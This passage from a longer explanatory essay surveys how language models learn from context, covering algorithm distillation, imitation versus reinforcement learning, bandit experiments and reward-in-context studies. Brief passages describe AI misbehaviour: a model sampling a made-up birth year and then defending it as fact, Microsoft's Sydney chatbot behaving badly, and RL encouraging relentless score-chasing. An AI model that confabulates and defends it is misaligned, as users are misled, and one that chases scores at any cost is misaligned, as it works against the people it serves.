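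The choice of environment matters for this test. If the Dark Room histories stop when the teacher reaches the goal in half its episodes, a student that always returns to the last rewarded position would soon do better and pass without having learned a general method. A failure could also mislead, because a transformer may break down on inputs longer than those in training even if it has learned a sound update rule. A convincing test would need a task in which further progress depends on strategies absent from the shortened histories, and a context long enough to hold the evidence for them. It would also need to compare the student with the original teacher, allowed to continue learning past the point where the histories stop.

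## What imitating human text passes on to a model that acts

Algorithm distillation trains a model only on records of learning. Human text also contains such records, mixed in with other writing. For example, a programmer posts an error message, tries the first suggested fix, reports that it failed and tries another. A model that learns to predict such threads may pick up some of the programmer's way of responding to failure without ever being rewarded for fixing a program.

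### Gwern's account

Gwern, an independent researcher and essayist, offers the strongest version of this idea. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern argues that neural networks generalise better and become more Bayesian with more data, more computation and harder problems. In later comments, Gwern calls what language models do "Bayesian meta-imitation learning".

Every document has an author whose knowledge, aims and habits the text usually doesn't state. These traits are the hidden task in posterior prediction, so a good predictor has to infer them, often from little evidence. Gwern estimates that the words "Hitler says" contain fewer than 40 bits of information, yet they are enough to identify the speaker. A longer prompt might indicate that the author is American, honest and writing on a forum. The model can keep the fact that the author makes typos and discard the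 exact misspellings.

Authors also react to events, so predicting them requires some model of how they learn. Suppose that after a failed test, experienced programmers change their code 90% of the time and beginners 50% of the time, and that both are equally common. A predictor should expect a change with a probability of 70%. If the author has already responded to two failures by changing the code, the probability that they are experienced rises to

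$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.76$$

and the forecast of another change rises to about 81%. The predictor has inferred who is acting and how that person responds to feedback. If a program now samples the next action from the forecast and carries it out, the model behaves like someone who responds to feedback in that way.

However, text is an incomplete record of learning, because it mostly records what people produced and leaves out much of what they saw and did beforehand. A published proof, for example, seldom includes the author's failed attempts. Gwern notes that a model trained only on one person's writing would know far less than that person, who has learned much more about, say, George Washington than they ever wrote down.

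### Likelihood and reward

Gwern also calls this view "Bayesian meta-RL", but the two kinds of training select weights differently. Meta-RL looks for the weights that earn the most reward over whole episodes:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\pi_\theta,\, \tau)}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $h$ is a history that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces by acting in the task. Pretraining instead minimises the behavioural-cloning loss, which contains no reward, so the model learns to reproduce bad habits as faithfully as good ones. Pretraining also never includes the consequences of the model's own actions.

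Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the players in the training data stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. In the long run, they spend 80% of their time on the better machine and win 68% of their games. A model that imitates them perfectly also wins 68%, however many records of their play it has seen. Meta-RL would favour a network that kept count of its wins, and that network's win rate would approach 80% in a long game.

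The two objectives lead to the same behaviour when the demonstrators explore and learn as well as possible, as in Duan's experiment with the Gittins strategy. A prompt can also get the model to imitate the better demonstrators, and choosing the most probable action can filter out their random mistakes. Neither would help with the slot machines, where every player has the same systematic habit. "Meta-imitation" is therefore the more accurate name for what pretraining does. How much learning ability it passes on depends on how much human experimentation the text shows, and on whether a model can apply what it has read to situations nobody wrote about.

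### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A common objection is that a model can learn only correlations from passive data. Someone who watches a barometer fall before every storm can't tell whether the barometer causes the storm. They would have to move the needle themselves and see whether a storm follows. Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causality, has argued that a system that only fits observed data cannot get beyond association.

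Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept that a system has to intervene to discover a new causal structure, but argue that it can passively learn how to intervene. Suppose the training data show an expert who first changes every variable in turn and then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a routine that is easy to copy. Once the imitator has carried it out in a new situation, it has all the information it needs for the second part.

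In Lampinen and colleagues' simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced each other in a way that changed every episode. An expert had five steps to set variables to high or low values and observe the effects, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a transformer-based agent only to imitate the expert's actions. D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the tests it was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments.

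The agent earned close to the best possible reward. It also matched the optimal choices more often than four simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, or relying on correlations. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they could only observe the variables, not change them. The result also depended on variety in the training data, which contained 1,277 different causal structures. When trained on 428 structures, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

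In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. The agent correctly tested sets of five variables that it had never seen together. This is still a limited kind of experimentation, since the cue identified the variables to test and the agent only had to apply a routine it had seen many times, rather than devise one.

Explanations became important in a harder task. The agent saw a room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined the reward, but the agent wasn't told which. It could make an object unique in one feature with a magic wand, then pick up an object to see whether it earned a reward. Agents learned this much better if they also had to predict explanations during training, such as a sentence saying that shape was the correct feature. In another test, the rewarded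 object was always unique in all three features, so the rewards alone couldn't show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature.

Lampinen and colleagues then turned the task into text for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features mattered, followed by a test game in which the third did. Chinchilla chose experiments from a list, read the results and then picked an object. It usually picked the right one, but only if the example games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Without these, it had some success with the two familiar features but failed to generalise to the third.

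The researchers gave the model considerable help. They tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the familiar features. The expert in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture in a fixed order. Performance fell drastically when texture was the new feature and the expert instead stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. In those examples, the expert never tested texture or continued after two failures.

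Even so, the experiments answer the objection about passive data. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper still come from interventions, even for someone who only reads the paper. Pretraining text is full of other people's interventions, often with an explanation of what happened. Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies, partly because a model can misinterpret its own actions.

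### When an imitator treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Call them A and B, and let each be equally likely to hold the prize. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who watches the demonstrator choose A can apply Bayes' rule:

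$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{chose A}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

When the demonstrator chooses a box, the model is right to infer that the prize is there, because the demonstrator knows where it is. But a model trained on these demonstrations then has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and a program picks A at random. If the model updates on this choice as it would on the demonstrator's, it becomes certain that the prize is in A, although the probability is still 1/2. It would have become just as certain about B if the program had picked B. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

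The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which Pearl's notation writes as $do(\cdot)$. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so it carries no information about what would normally have caused that variable. The belief about the prize then stays where it was, and changes only when the model sees what is in the box:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

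Here $\theta$ is the location of the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result. Ordinary conditioning causes the delusion by including another factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the demonstrator would have chosen $a$.

A self-deluding model can even gain confidence from failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knew which was best and played it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator begins with no idea which is best, tries machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is best becomes

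$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac13$$

which is higher than the 1/5 it started with. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13. In the simulation, two of the three runs that counted their own actions as evidence settled mainly on a wrong machine, and one of them played it 19 times out of 20. All three runs that used interventions ended up playing mostly the best one.

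In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but a language model receives both as tokens. Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure painter, and it samples "1957" from a wide range of possibilities. People who write down a specific year usually know it, so the model may continue as such a person would and defend the date. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and large when it leaves them ambiguous. They also warn that training a new model on text that contains such guesses will confirm the old model's errors.

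Asking for a good result doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose people open boxes at random to look for a prize, and we train a model to predict their choices after a label for whether they won. Given the label "won", the model still picks a box at random, but now predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The label recorded the outcome of past games, so writing it at the start of a new one doesn't make the chosen box any more likely to hold the prize.

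Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an adaptive imitator seems to contradict Lampinen's results, but the demonstrators differ in what they know. Lampinen's experts began each game by experimenting, so their early actions revealed no hidden knowledge, and their later ones depended on results the imitator could also see. The same is true of the teachers in algorithm distillation. The box demonstrator, by contrast, acted on information missing from the record. Human text contains both kinds of author. Someone debugging a program in public often starts out as ignorant as the reader, while someone writing an encyclopedia article has looked up the facts beforehand.

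### Correcting the learner's own behaviour

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to change the training data. The learner acts, its action goes into the history, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the history contains the learner's. The learner chose its actions without knowing the hidden facts, so the network learns not to treat those actions as evidence about the facts.

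This requires an expert who is available during training. If the learner opens B and the recorded demonstrator opened A, the recording can't show what the demonstrator would have done after opening B. More recordings don't help, because another recording that begins with B may come from a game where the prize was somewhere else.

Robotics researchers had already developed a similar procedure for a different problem, which is that a cloned policy drifts into situations its training data doesn't cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly the errors can build up. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert encounters, its expected extra loss over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one early mistake can spoil every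 later step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the extra loss can reach 10, on a scale where a single wrong step adds at most 1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
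4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training data as gradually adapting to the learner's own behaviour. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds the main part of the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner encounters, and $u$ is the most one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. In tests on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

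Drift and self-delusion are separate problems. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would have no drift to correct, so DAgger would add little. The learner could still delude itself, because a prediction that is correct after a demonstrator opens A is wrong after the learner opens A by chance.

Ordinary pretraining includes neither kind of correction, but later stages of training can. In on-policy distillation, which Gwern's *‘imitation learning’ directory* labels "DAgger for LLMs", a student model writes text and a stronger model provides the training signal for each token. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, with a score in place of the expert's answer. This is a reason to expect both methods to improve a model's behaviour more than their share of the training data would suggest.

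### How much still comes from imitation

Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct or its code passes the tests. If this training accounts for most of what current models can do, a theory of imitation explains little about them. In 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, though he didn't dispute that RLVR makes a large practical difference.

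Byrnes first argues that RLVR supplies far less information than pretraining. Pretraining scores a prediction at every token, whereas a 10,000-token attempt at a maths problem may only be marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit. He suggests that even if RLVR used half of the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. Commenters replied that a few bits can matter more than many others. For example, knowing which pastry a particular bakery sells has little to do with how well a model reasons, but it also counts as information. Another commenter asked why companies would spend perhaps a fifth of their computation on something so inefficient. Byrnes then reworded his claim to be about information rather than capabilities.

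Byrnes also points to the models' chains of thought. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, yet the reasoning still looks largely like human writing. A critic objected that readable words can accompany unfamiliar computation inside the network. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks that if RL had completely transformed the models, it would show in the text.

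Several 2025 studies support his side. Yue and colleagues found that base models could usually solve the same problems as their RLVR-trained versions, given up to about a thousand tries. Karan and Du got base models to perform comparably to RL-trained ones by using a better method to sample their answers. Venhoff and colleagues concluded from interpretability work that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, such as backtracking.

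By contrast, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged RL produced solutions that the base model never found, however many attempts it made. Byrnes doubts that these solutions were new in kind. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which is effectively never. If RL raises its success rate per step to 95% without teaching it any new steps, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time.

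Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Byrnes proposes measuring each stage by how much it raises the probability of success. In his made-up example, imitation raises the probability from almost nothing to 0.1%, a contribution of 322 bits, and RL then raises it to 90%, a contribution of 10 bits. This measure will favour pretraining on almost any task, because producing grammatical English already takes an enormous number of bits. It is little help in identifying which stage limits what a model can do next.

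Critics of Byrnes see RL becoming more important relative to pretraining. One forum writer suggested thinking of leading models as RL systems that start from a text predictor, and saw no reason for them to stop at the level of the best humans in coding or mathematics. Levoso argued that the growing share of RL should make people less confident that abilities come mostly from pretraining, and that older papers will soon be less relevant. The studies on both sides have a serious weakness because they tested open models from 2025 or earlier, as Byrnes acknowledges, and companies have since scaled up RL considerably.

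Imitation learning and RL also overlap. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of describing RL for language models, in which the state is just the text so far, reduces the problem to one that hardly needs RL methods. If a company trains a model to predict its own successful attempts, the training objective is imitation, but reward determines which attempts the model imitates. If a second company then trains its model on the first model's reasoning, Byrnes counts that as RL, although the second company only used next-token prediction.

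Recent mathematical results by language models don't settle the dispute, because mathematics offers both a large human literature to imitate and answers that a program can check. A field with checkable answers and almost no human writing would better separate the effects of the two. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that used RL to learn chess and Go by playing against itself, went far beyond centuries of human expertise within days. Byrnes says he has seen nothing comparable from a language model.

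He cares about the answer partly because of safety. He argues that models that imitate people tend to fail in human ways, while RL encourages the relentless pursuit of a high score. His example of human-like failure is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL training and behaved badly in a recognisably human way.

One commenter on his argument asked whether anyone had given a leading 2026 base model a thousand attempts at current programming and mathematics tests. That would repeat Yue's comparison on the models now under debate, but it requires access to the base models, which the leading companies generally don't release.

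## Whether language models learn from reward in the context

To test whether imitation has taught a language model to respond to feedback, researchers can give it a numerical reward after each attempt at a task and check whether later attempts earn more. The cleanest test is a bandit problem, in which the model repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. The best strategies for these problems are well understood, and if the machines have meaningless names, only the rewards indicate which one is best.

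### Bandits in a prompt

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the plainest prompt, which listed every earlier choice and its result, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button early in more than 60% of its 500-round games. Longer games wouldn't fix this, because GPT-4 can't learn more about a button it never presses.

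A greedy player has the same weakness. Suppose it presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the other four gives a reward is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 87%. When both happen, the best button's average is zero and another button's average will always be above zero, so the player never presses the best button again. This alone causes the player to fail in about 35% of games. In simulated 100-round games, the greedy player never pressed the best button during the second half 48% of the time, compared with 2% for UCB.

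In five of its ten games, GPT-4 with the plain prompt never pressed the best button in the second half. Total reward over 100 rounds was too noisy to reveal this problem, and GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of Thompson sampling.

Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both this failure and the opposite one, pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout. That combination was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a reminder to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's presses and average payout. It never pressed the best button in the second half of 3% of its 200-round games, compared with 12% when the raw history replaced the summary. The summary came from a program outside the model, so that program did part of the learning.

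*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters on text classification. The models received a reward for each answer but never saw the correct label. According to the project page, *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, performance quickly degenerated when the prompt contained all past episodes. Monea and colleagues instead used a random sample of past episodes with positive rewards. Because this prompt contains only successful answers, learning from it resembles ordinary in-context learning from examples that the model found for itself.

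*Beyond Numeric Rewards*, by Xia, Liu and colleagues, tests a variant in which the model picks two options per round and is told only which one won. The best language models had low short-term losses without any training for the task.

More recent models can match a standard algorithm, UCB, on easy bandits, provided the names of the options don't mislead them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points and measured the points lost as a share of the maximum possible loss. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B lost 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 0.15, both within 0.01 of UCB. The rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

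When the researchers named the best option "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", Qwen's loss rose to 0.79 and Gemini's to 0.27. In human text, something called "Highest" usually ranks highest, and this expectation kept Qwen from exploring further. The models also explored much more when the researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, making the rewards −25, −50 and −75, although this doesn't change which option is best. Austin and colleagues attribute the extra exploration to the way people use numbers in pretraining text.

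Language models still have difficulty with noisy measurements, at least without much reasoning. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how models allocate a limited number of measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.93 points through poor exploration and 0.16 through its final selection, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so these results may understate what they can do in normal use.

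### Attempts and scores as feedback

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks with open-ended answers. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the attempt and its score go into the next prompt. In the main version, the instructions alternate each round between asking for something completely different from all earlier attempts and asking for an answer that will get a higher score.

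In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 played the game and scored each of its own steps by whether 24 could still be reached. One attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13 began with $9+10=19$ and $19-13=6$, which earned 3 points each, and ended with $6+4=10$, which earned none. The scores show that the last step was the mistake, since $6\times4$ would have given 24. With this scoring, the model solved 90% of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts per problem. Independent attempts solved 49%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers, solved 47%, and Reflexion, in which it writes a reflection after each attempt, solved 44%.

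In the creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs that end in prescribed sentences. An automatic judge preferred the resulting texts to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to the best of the independent attempts in 94%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100, compared with 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts.

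The results on competition mathematics were more mixed. On HMMT, a contest for high-school students, the method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 9% to 33% with reasoning mode off, compared with 23% for Reflexion. With reasoning on, the method tied with Reflexion at 60%, and on another contest, AIME, it scored 80%, compared with 83% for Self-Refine. The scores in these tests depended on knowing the correct answers.

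Song and colleagues also ran tests without useful rewards. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and when they removed the rewards and only asked for something different each time. Neither test isolates the effect of the rewards. Setting them all to zero falsely indicates that every attempt failed, and the version without rewards also lacked the instruction to improve on earlier attempts.

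A more convincing test used 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model saw only a paper's title and tried to reproduce its abstract, and the reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it recovered. Its earlier attempts gave it information about that wording only through their scores. Over 200 rounds the model recovered 59% of the wording, compared with 44% for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 46% for Reflexion. This measure doesn't penalise extra words, so part of the gain may come from longer abstracts.

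### The same attempts with different rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the attempts the same but replaced the true rewards with random ones, removed them, or flipped them. With flipped rewards, a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared to have passed 10%. The main experiments used Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems.

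Accumulating attempts in the prompt gave better results than making independent attempts in every condition, even with flipped rewards. Flipping the rewards lowered scores slightly on the programming problems. Random rewards did about as well as true ones. On one programming set, the advantage of true rewards over random ones was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.098, so true rewards could still have a modest benefit.

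The researchers then gave six models the same five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over independent attempts. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. The remaining 14 improved and did best with true rewards.

The count of 14 is less informative than it looks. If rewards had no effect and no two conditions tied, true rewards would come out best by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved cases, or about 49. A count as low as 14 suggests many ties, for instance because the model solved a problem completely in every condition. A tie counts as evidence that the reward didn't matter.

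Kwon and colleagues also measured how much an attempt in the prompt makes the model inclined to repeat it. Their leave-one-out measure compares the attempt's probability when it is in the prompt with its probability when only the other attempts are:

$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $M$ is the set of ten attempts in the prompt, $\tau$ is one of them, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. For the worst attempt in each set, without any rewards, the difference was 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. Labelling the worst attempt as the best raised the difference to 0.474. The increase of 0.058 is 14% of 0.416, so Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward matters about 14% as much as the attempt's presence.

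The estimate of the reward's effect depends on the comparison. When the worst attempt was shown with its true, low reward, the measure was 0.360, so relabeling that attempt as the best changed the measure by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of including the attempt at all. The reward also had a larger effect when the researchers counted how often the model's program matched an attempt exactly.

| Content of the prompt | Repeats worst attempt | Repeats best attempt |
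|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt last | 3.2% | over 13% |
| True rewards, and the model writes a short thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

For the best attempt, adding true rewards raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempts without rewards. Position had a much larger effect, but only for the best attempt. The model might be responding to either a high reward or better code in a prominent place. Flipping the reward of the last attempt would distinguish these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues don't report this test.

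Other changes had little effect. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the share of programs that matched any earlier attempt from about 30% to 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at 30%.

In the corruption tests, Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of earlier programs, spliced two programs together, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. Average scores on one programming set stayed between 0.24 and 0.25, about the same as with intact attempts, but fell to 0.12 when the attempts came from another problem. They conclude that the attempts must be relevant but need not be correct, and compare this to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt in-context learning. On ScienceWorld, however, attempts at another task worked about as well as the model's own history.

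### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, language models took some account of rewards. Song and colleagues assigned high and low rewards at random and found that 597 of 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B changed their attention with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. In Kwon's study, replay rates also moved in the direction reinforcement learning predicts.

The studies differ in how much a reward adds to what the model can work out for itself. A model that knows how to program can often recognise a bad program by reading it, so a wrong score does limited harm. It can't judge a meaningless button or the abstract of a paper it has never read in the same way, and in those cases the models did learn from rewards. Kwon's results are therefore stronger evidence that models rely on their own judgement where they can than that they can't learn from reward.

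The form of the reward may explain part of the disagreement, including on ScienceWorld, which both groups used. Song's prompts attached rewards to individual actions, as in the Game of 24, whereas Kwon's gave the total for each episode, and a total doesn't show which action to change. Models may also learn better from rewards given in words than in numbers. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the scores with labels from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels hurt performance on ScienceWorld considerably more than flipping the numbers had.

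Song's models were also mostly larger than those Kwon and colleagues tested, which were three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and three small or mid-range commercial ones. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that models with more than 100 billion parameters might behave differently. Qwen-3.5-9B had to return only code or a single action, without reasoning. Letting it write a short thought first widened the gap between its best and worst attempts, as the table shows, though the model's own judgement of the code could also explain this.

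The alternating instructions in Song's method could also contribute to its results, but they don't seem to be enough to explain them. Asking for variety without giving rewards did much worse, even when a problem counted as solved after one success in 50 attempts, a measure that favors variety.

Written reflections can't explain the conflicting results, because both groups put raw attempts in the prompt. But they do limit Kwon's conclusion, since an agent that keeps notes may avoid repeating its old mistakes. When the researchers replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the share of programs that matched an earlier attempt fell to about 12%, below the 16% without any memory.

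### A correspondence with policy gradients

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) adapts the constructions for regression to show how attention could learn from scores. Its reference point is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that samples several outputs and changes the weights to make those with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

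In the construction, each token contains an output's vector $y_i$ and its score $r_i$. The keys keep only the score and the values keep only the output, so a layer of linear attention changes the vector $h$ at the current position as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

This pulls $h$ towards each output in proportion to its score. In a simplified one-layer model, the result is exactly a REINFORCE step on $h$ if the average score is subtracted from each score and the read-out compares $h$ directly with the output vectors.

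Suppose two outputs score 0.2 and 0.8. REINFORCE subtracts the average of 0.5 and uses −0.3 and 0.3, so it moves away from the worse output. With the raw scores, attention moves towards both, but more strongly towards the better one. This resembles Kwon's finding that showing a model a failed attempt makes the model more likely to repeat it. However, an attempt that scored zero would have no effect in this construction, whereas labelling every attempt as a failure barely reduced repetition in Kwon's experiments.

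Kaneko and Baldwin measured how closely five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, follow the predicted pattern. The models rewrote prompts for reading-comprehension and arithmetic questions, and each rewrite was scored on how well it worked. After the models saw eight rewrites with their scores, higher-scoring rewrites gained more probability, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.74. The changes in probability also resembled those from one real REINFORCE step, with cosine similarities above 0.45. This similarity is modest evidence that the two processes use the same algorithm, because any two procedures that raise the probability of nearly everything they see would also have a positive cosine similarity.

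Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to near zero, which Kaneko and Baldwin take as evidence that the scores cause the effect. This follows only if they compared the changes with the outputs' true scores. If they used the shuffled scores, a model that relied on those scores should have kept a high correlation. The interventions give clearer evidence, because halving the output of the heads that tracked scores most closely weakened the correlation by 31–42%, while halving random heads changed it by less than 5%.

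Another control directly contradicts Kwon's result. On the reading questions, ten rounds of rewriting raised accuracy by 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the model saw scores, but by only 0.02 when it didn't. It is hard to tell which of two prompts will work better just by reading them, so the scores probably gave the model information it couldn't supply itself.

### Reinforcement learning across several attempts

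Developers can also train language models to make better use of feedback. Ordinary RL scores each attempt separately, so an action that only reveals something useful for the next attempt earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give such actions credit for later success. Their method, LaMer, lets the model try a task up to three times from the same starting point and write a reflection after each failure. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

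$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. With the default $\gamma$ of 0.6, suppose a failed first attempt at Minesweeper reveals a mine and the second attempt earns a reward of 1. The actions in the first attempt then receive a credit of 0.6. If success comes only on the third attempt, they receive 0.36. The reflections also earn credit from the attempt that follows them.

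Training a language model on the reward it earns over a series of attempts is much closer to meta-RL than pretraining is. Duan's RL² is trained the same way, except that it carries memory between attempts in a hidden state instead of text. The boundary between meta-RL and ordinary RL is less sharp for long chains of thought, in which a model may try several approaches before it gives the answer that earns the reward. Yuxiao Qu and colleagues applied meta-RL to mathematical reasoning of this kind in 2025.

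Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with several ordinary RL methods, using the same number of attempts for each training update. The table compares LaMer with the strongest of the other methods on a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop.

| Task | RL, first attempt | RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
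| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect of a model that uses early attempts to gather information. Training took about twice as long, because each attempt could start only after the previous one finished.

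LaMer did best when the model kept only its reflections. On Minesweeper, its success rate within three attempts was 80.5% with reflections only, 69.5% with raw attempts only and 74.4% with both. On Sokoban, the rates were 56.4%, 34.8% and 55.9%. This fits Kwon's finding that models tend to repeat raw attempts kept in the context, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections work better because they are more concise.

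*MAGE* (2026) extends this approach to games against other players. The model plays several episodes against the same opponent, writes reflections between them, and trains on the reward from the final episode. Losing an early game doesn't lower that reward, so the model can use early games to learn how the opponent plays. Training against a pool of opponents discourages the model from memorising how to respond to just one.

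Training also helps with the bandit problems that GPT-4 failed at. In *EVOLvE*, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate bandit algorithms, and smaller models then explored better than larger ones on various tasks. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained by imitation or by RL performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, and RL generalised better to other families of bandits. The paper also reports that training can bias models towards exploitation, so a low average loss doesn't guarantee a sound exploration strategy.

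The evidence that such training transfers to new tasks is encouraging but narrow. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text simulation and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and 50.2% of the time at moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores shared the simulated household and much the same actions with the old ones. Jiang and colleagues leave adaptation to completely new environments for future work.

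## What models pick up from context and what needs new weights

A language model can get new information from its prompt or from further training. Information in the prompt is available immediately but only until the conversation ends, while training takes longer and has a lasting effect. What the model can do with the information also depends on the method, and researchers have tested this by giving a model the same material both ways.

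### The same facts by two routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught invented facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put the training documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them and then asked the questions without the documents.

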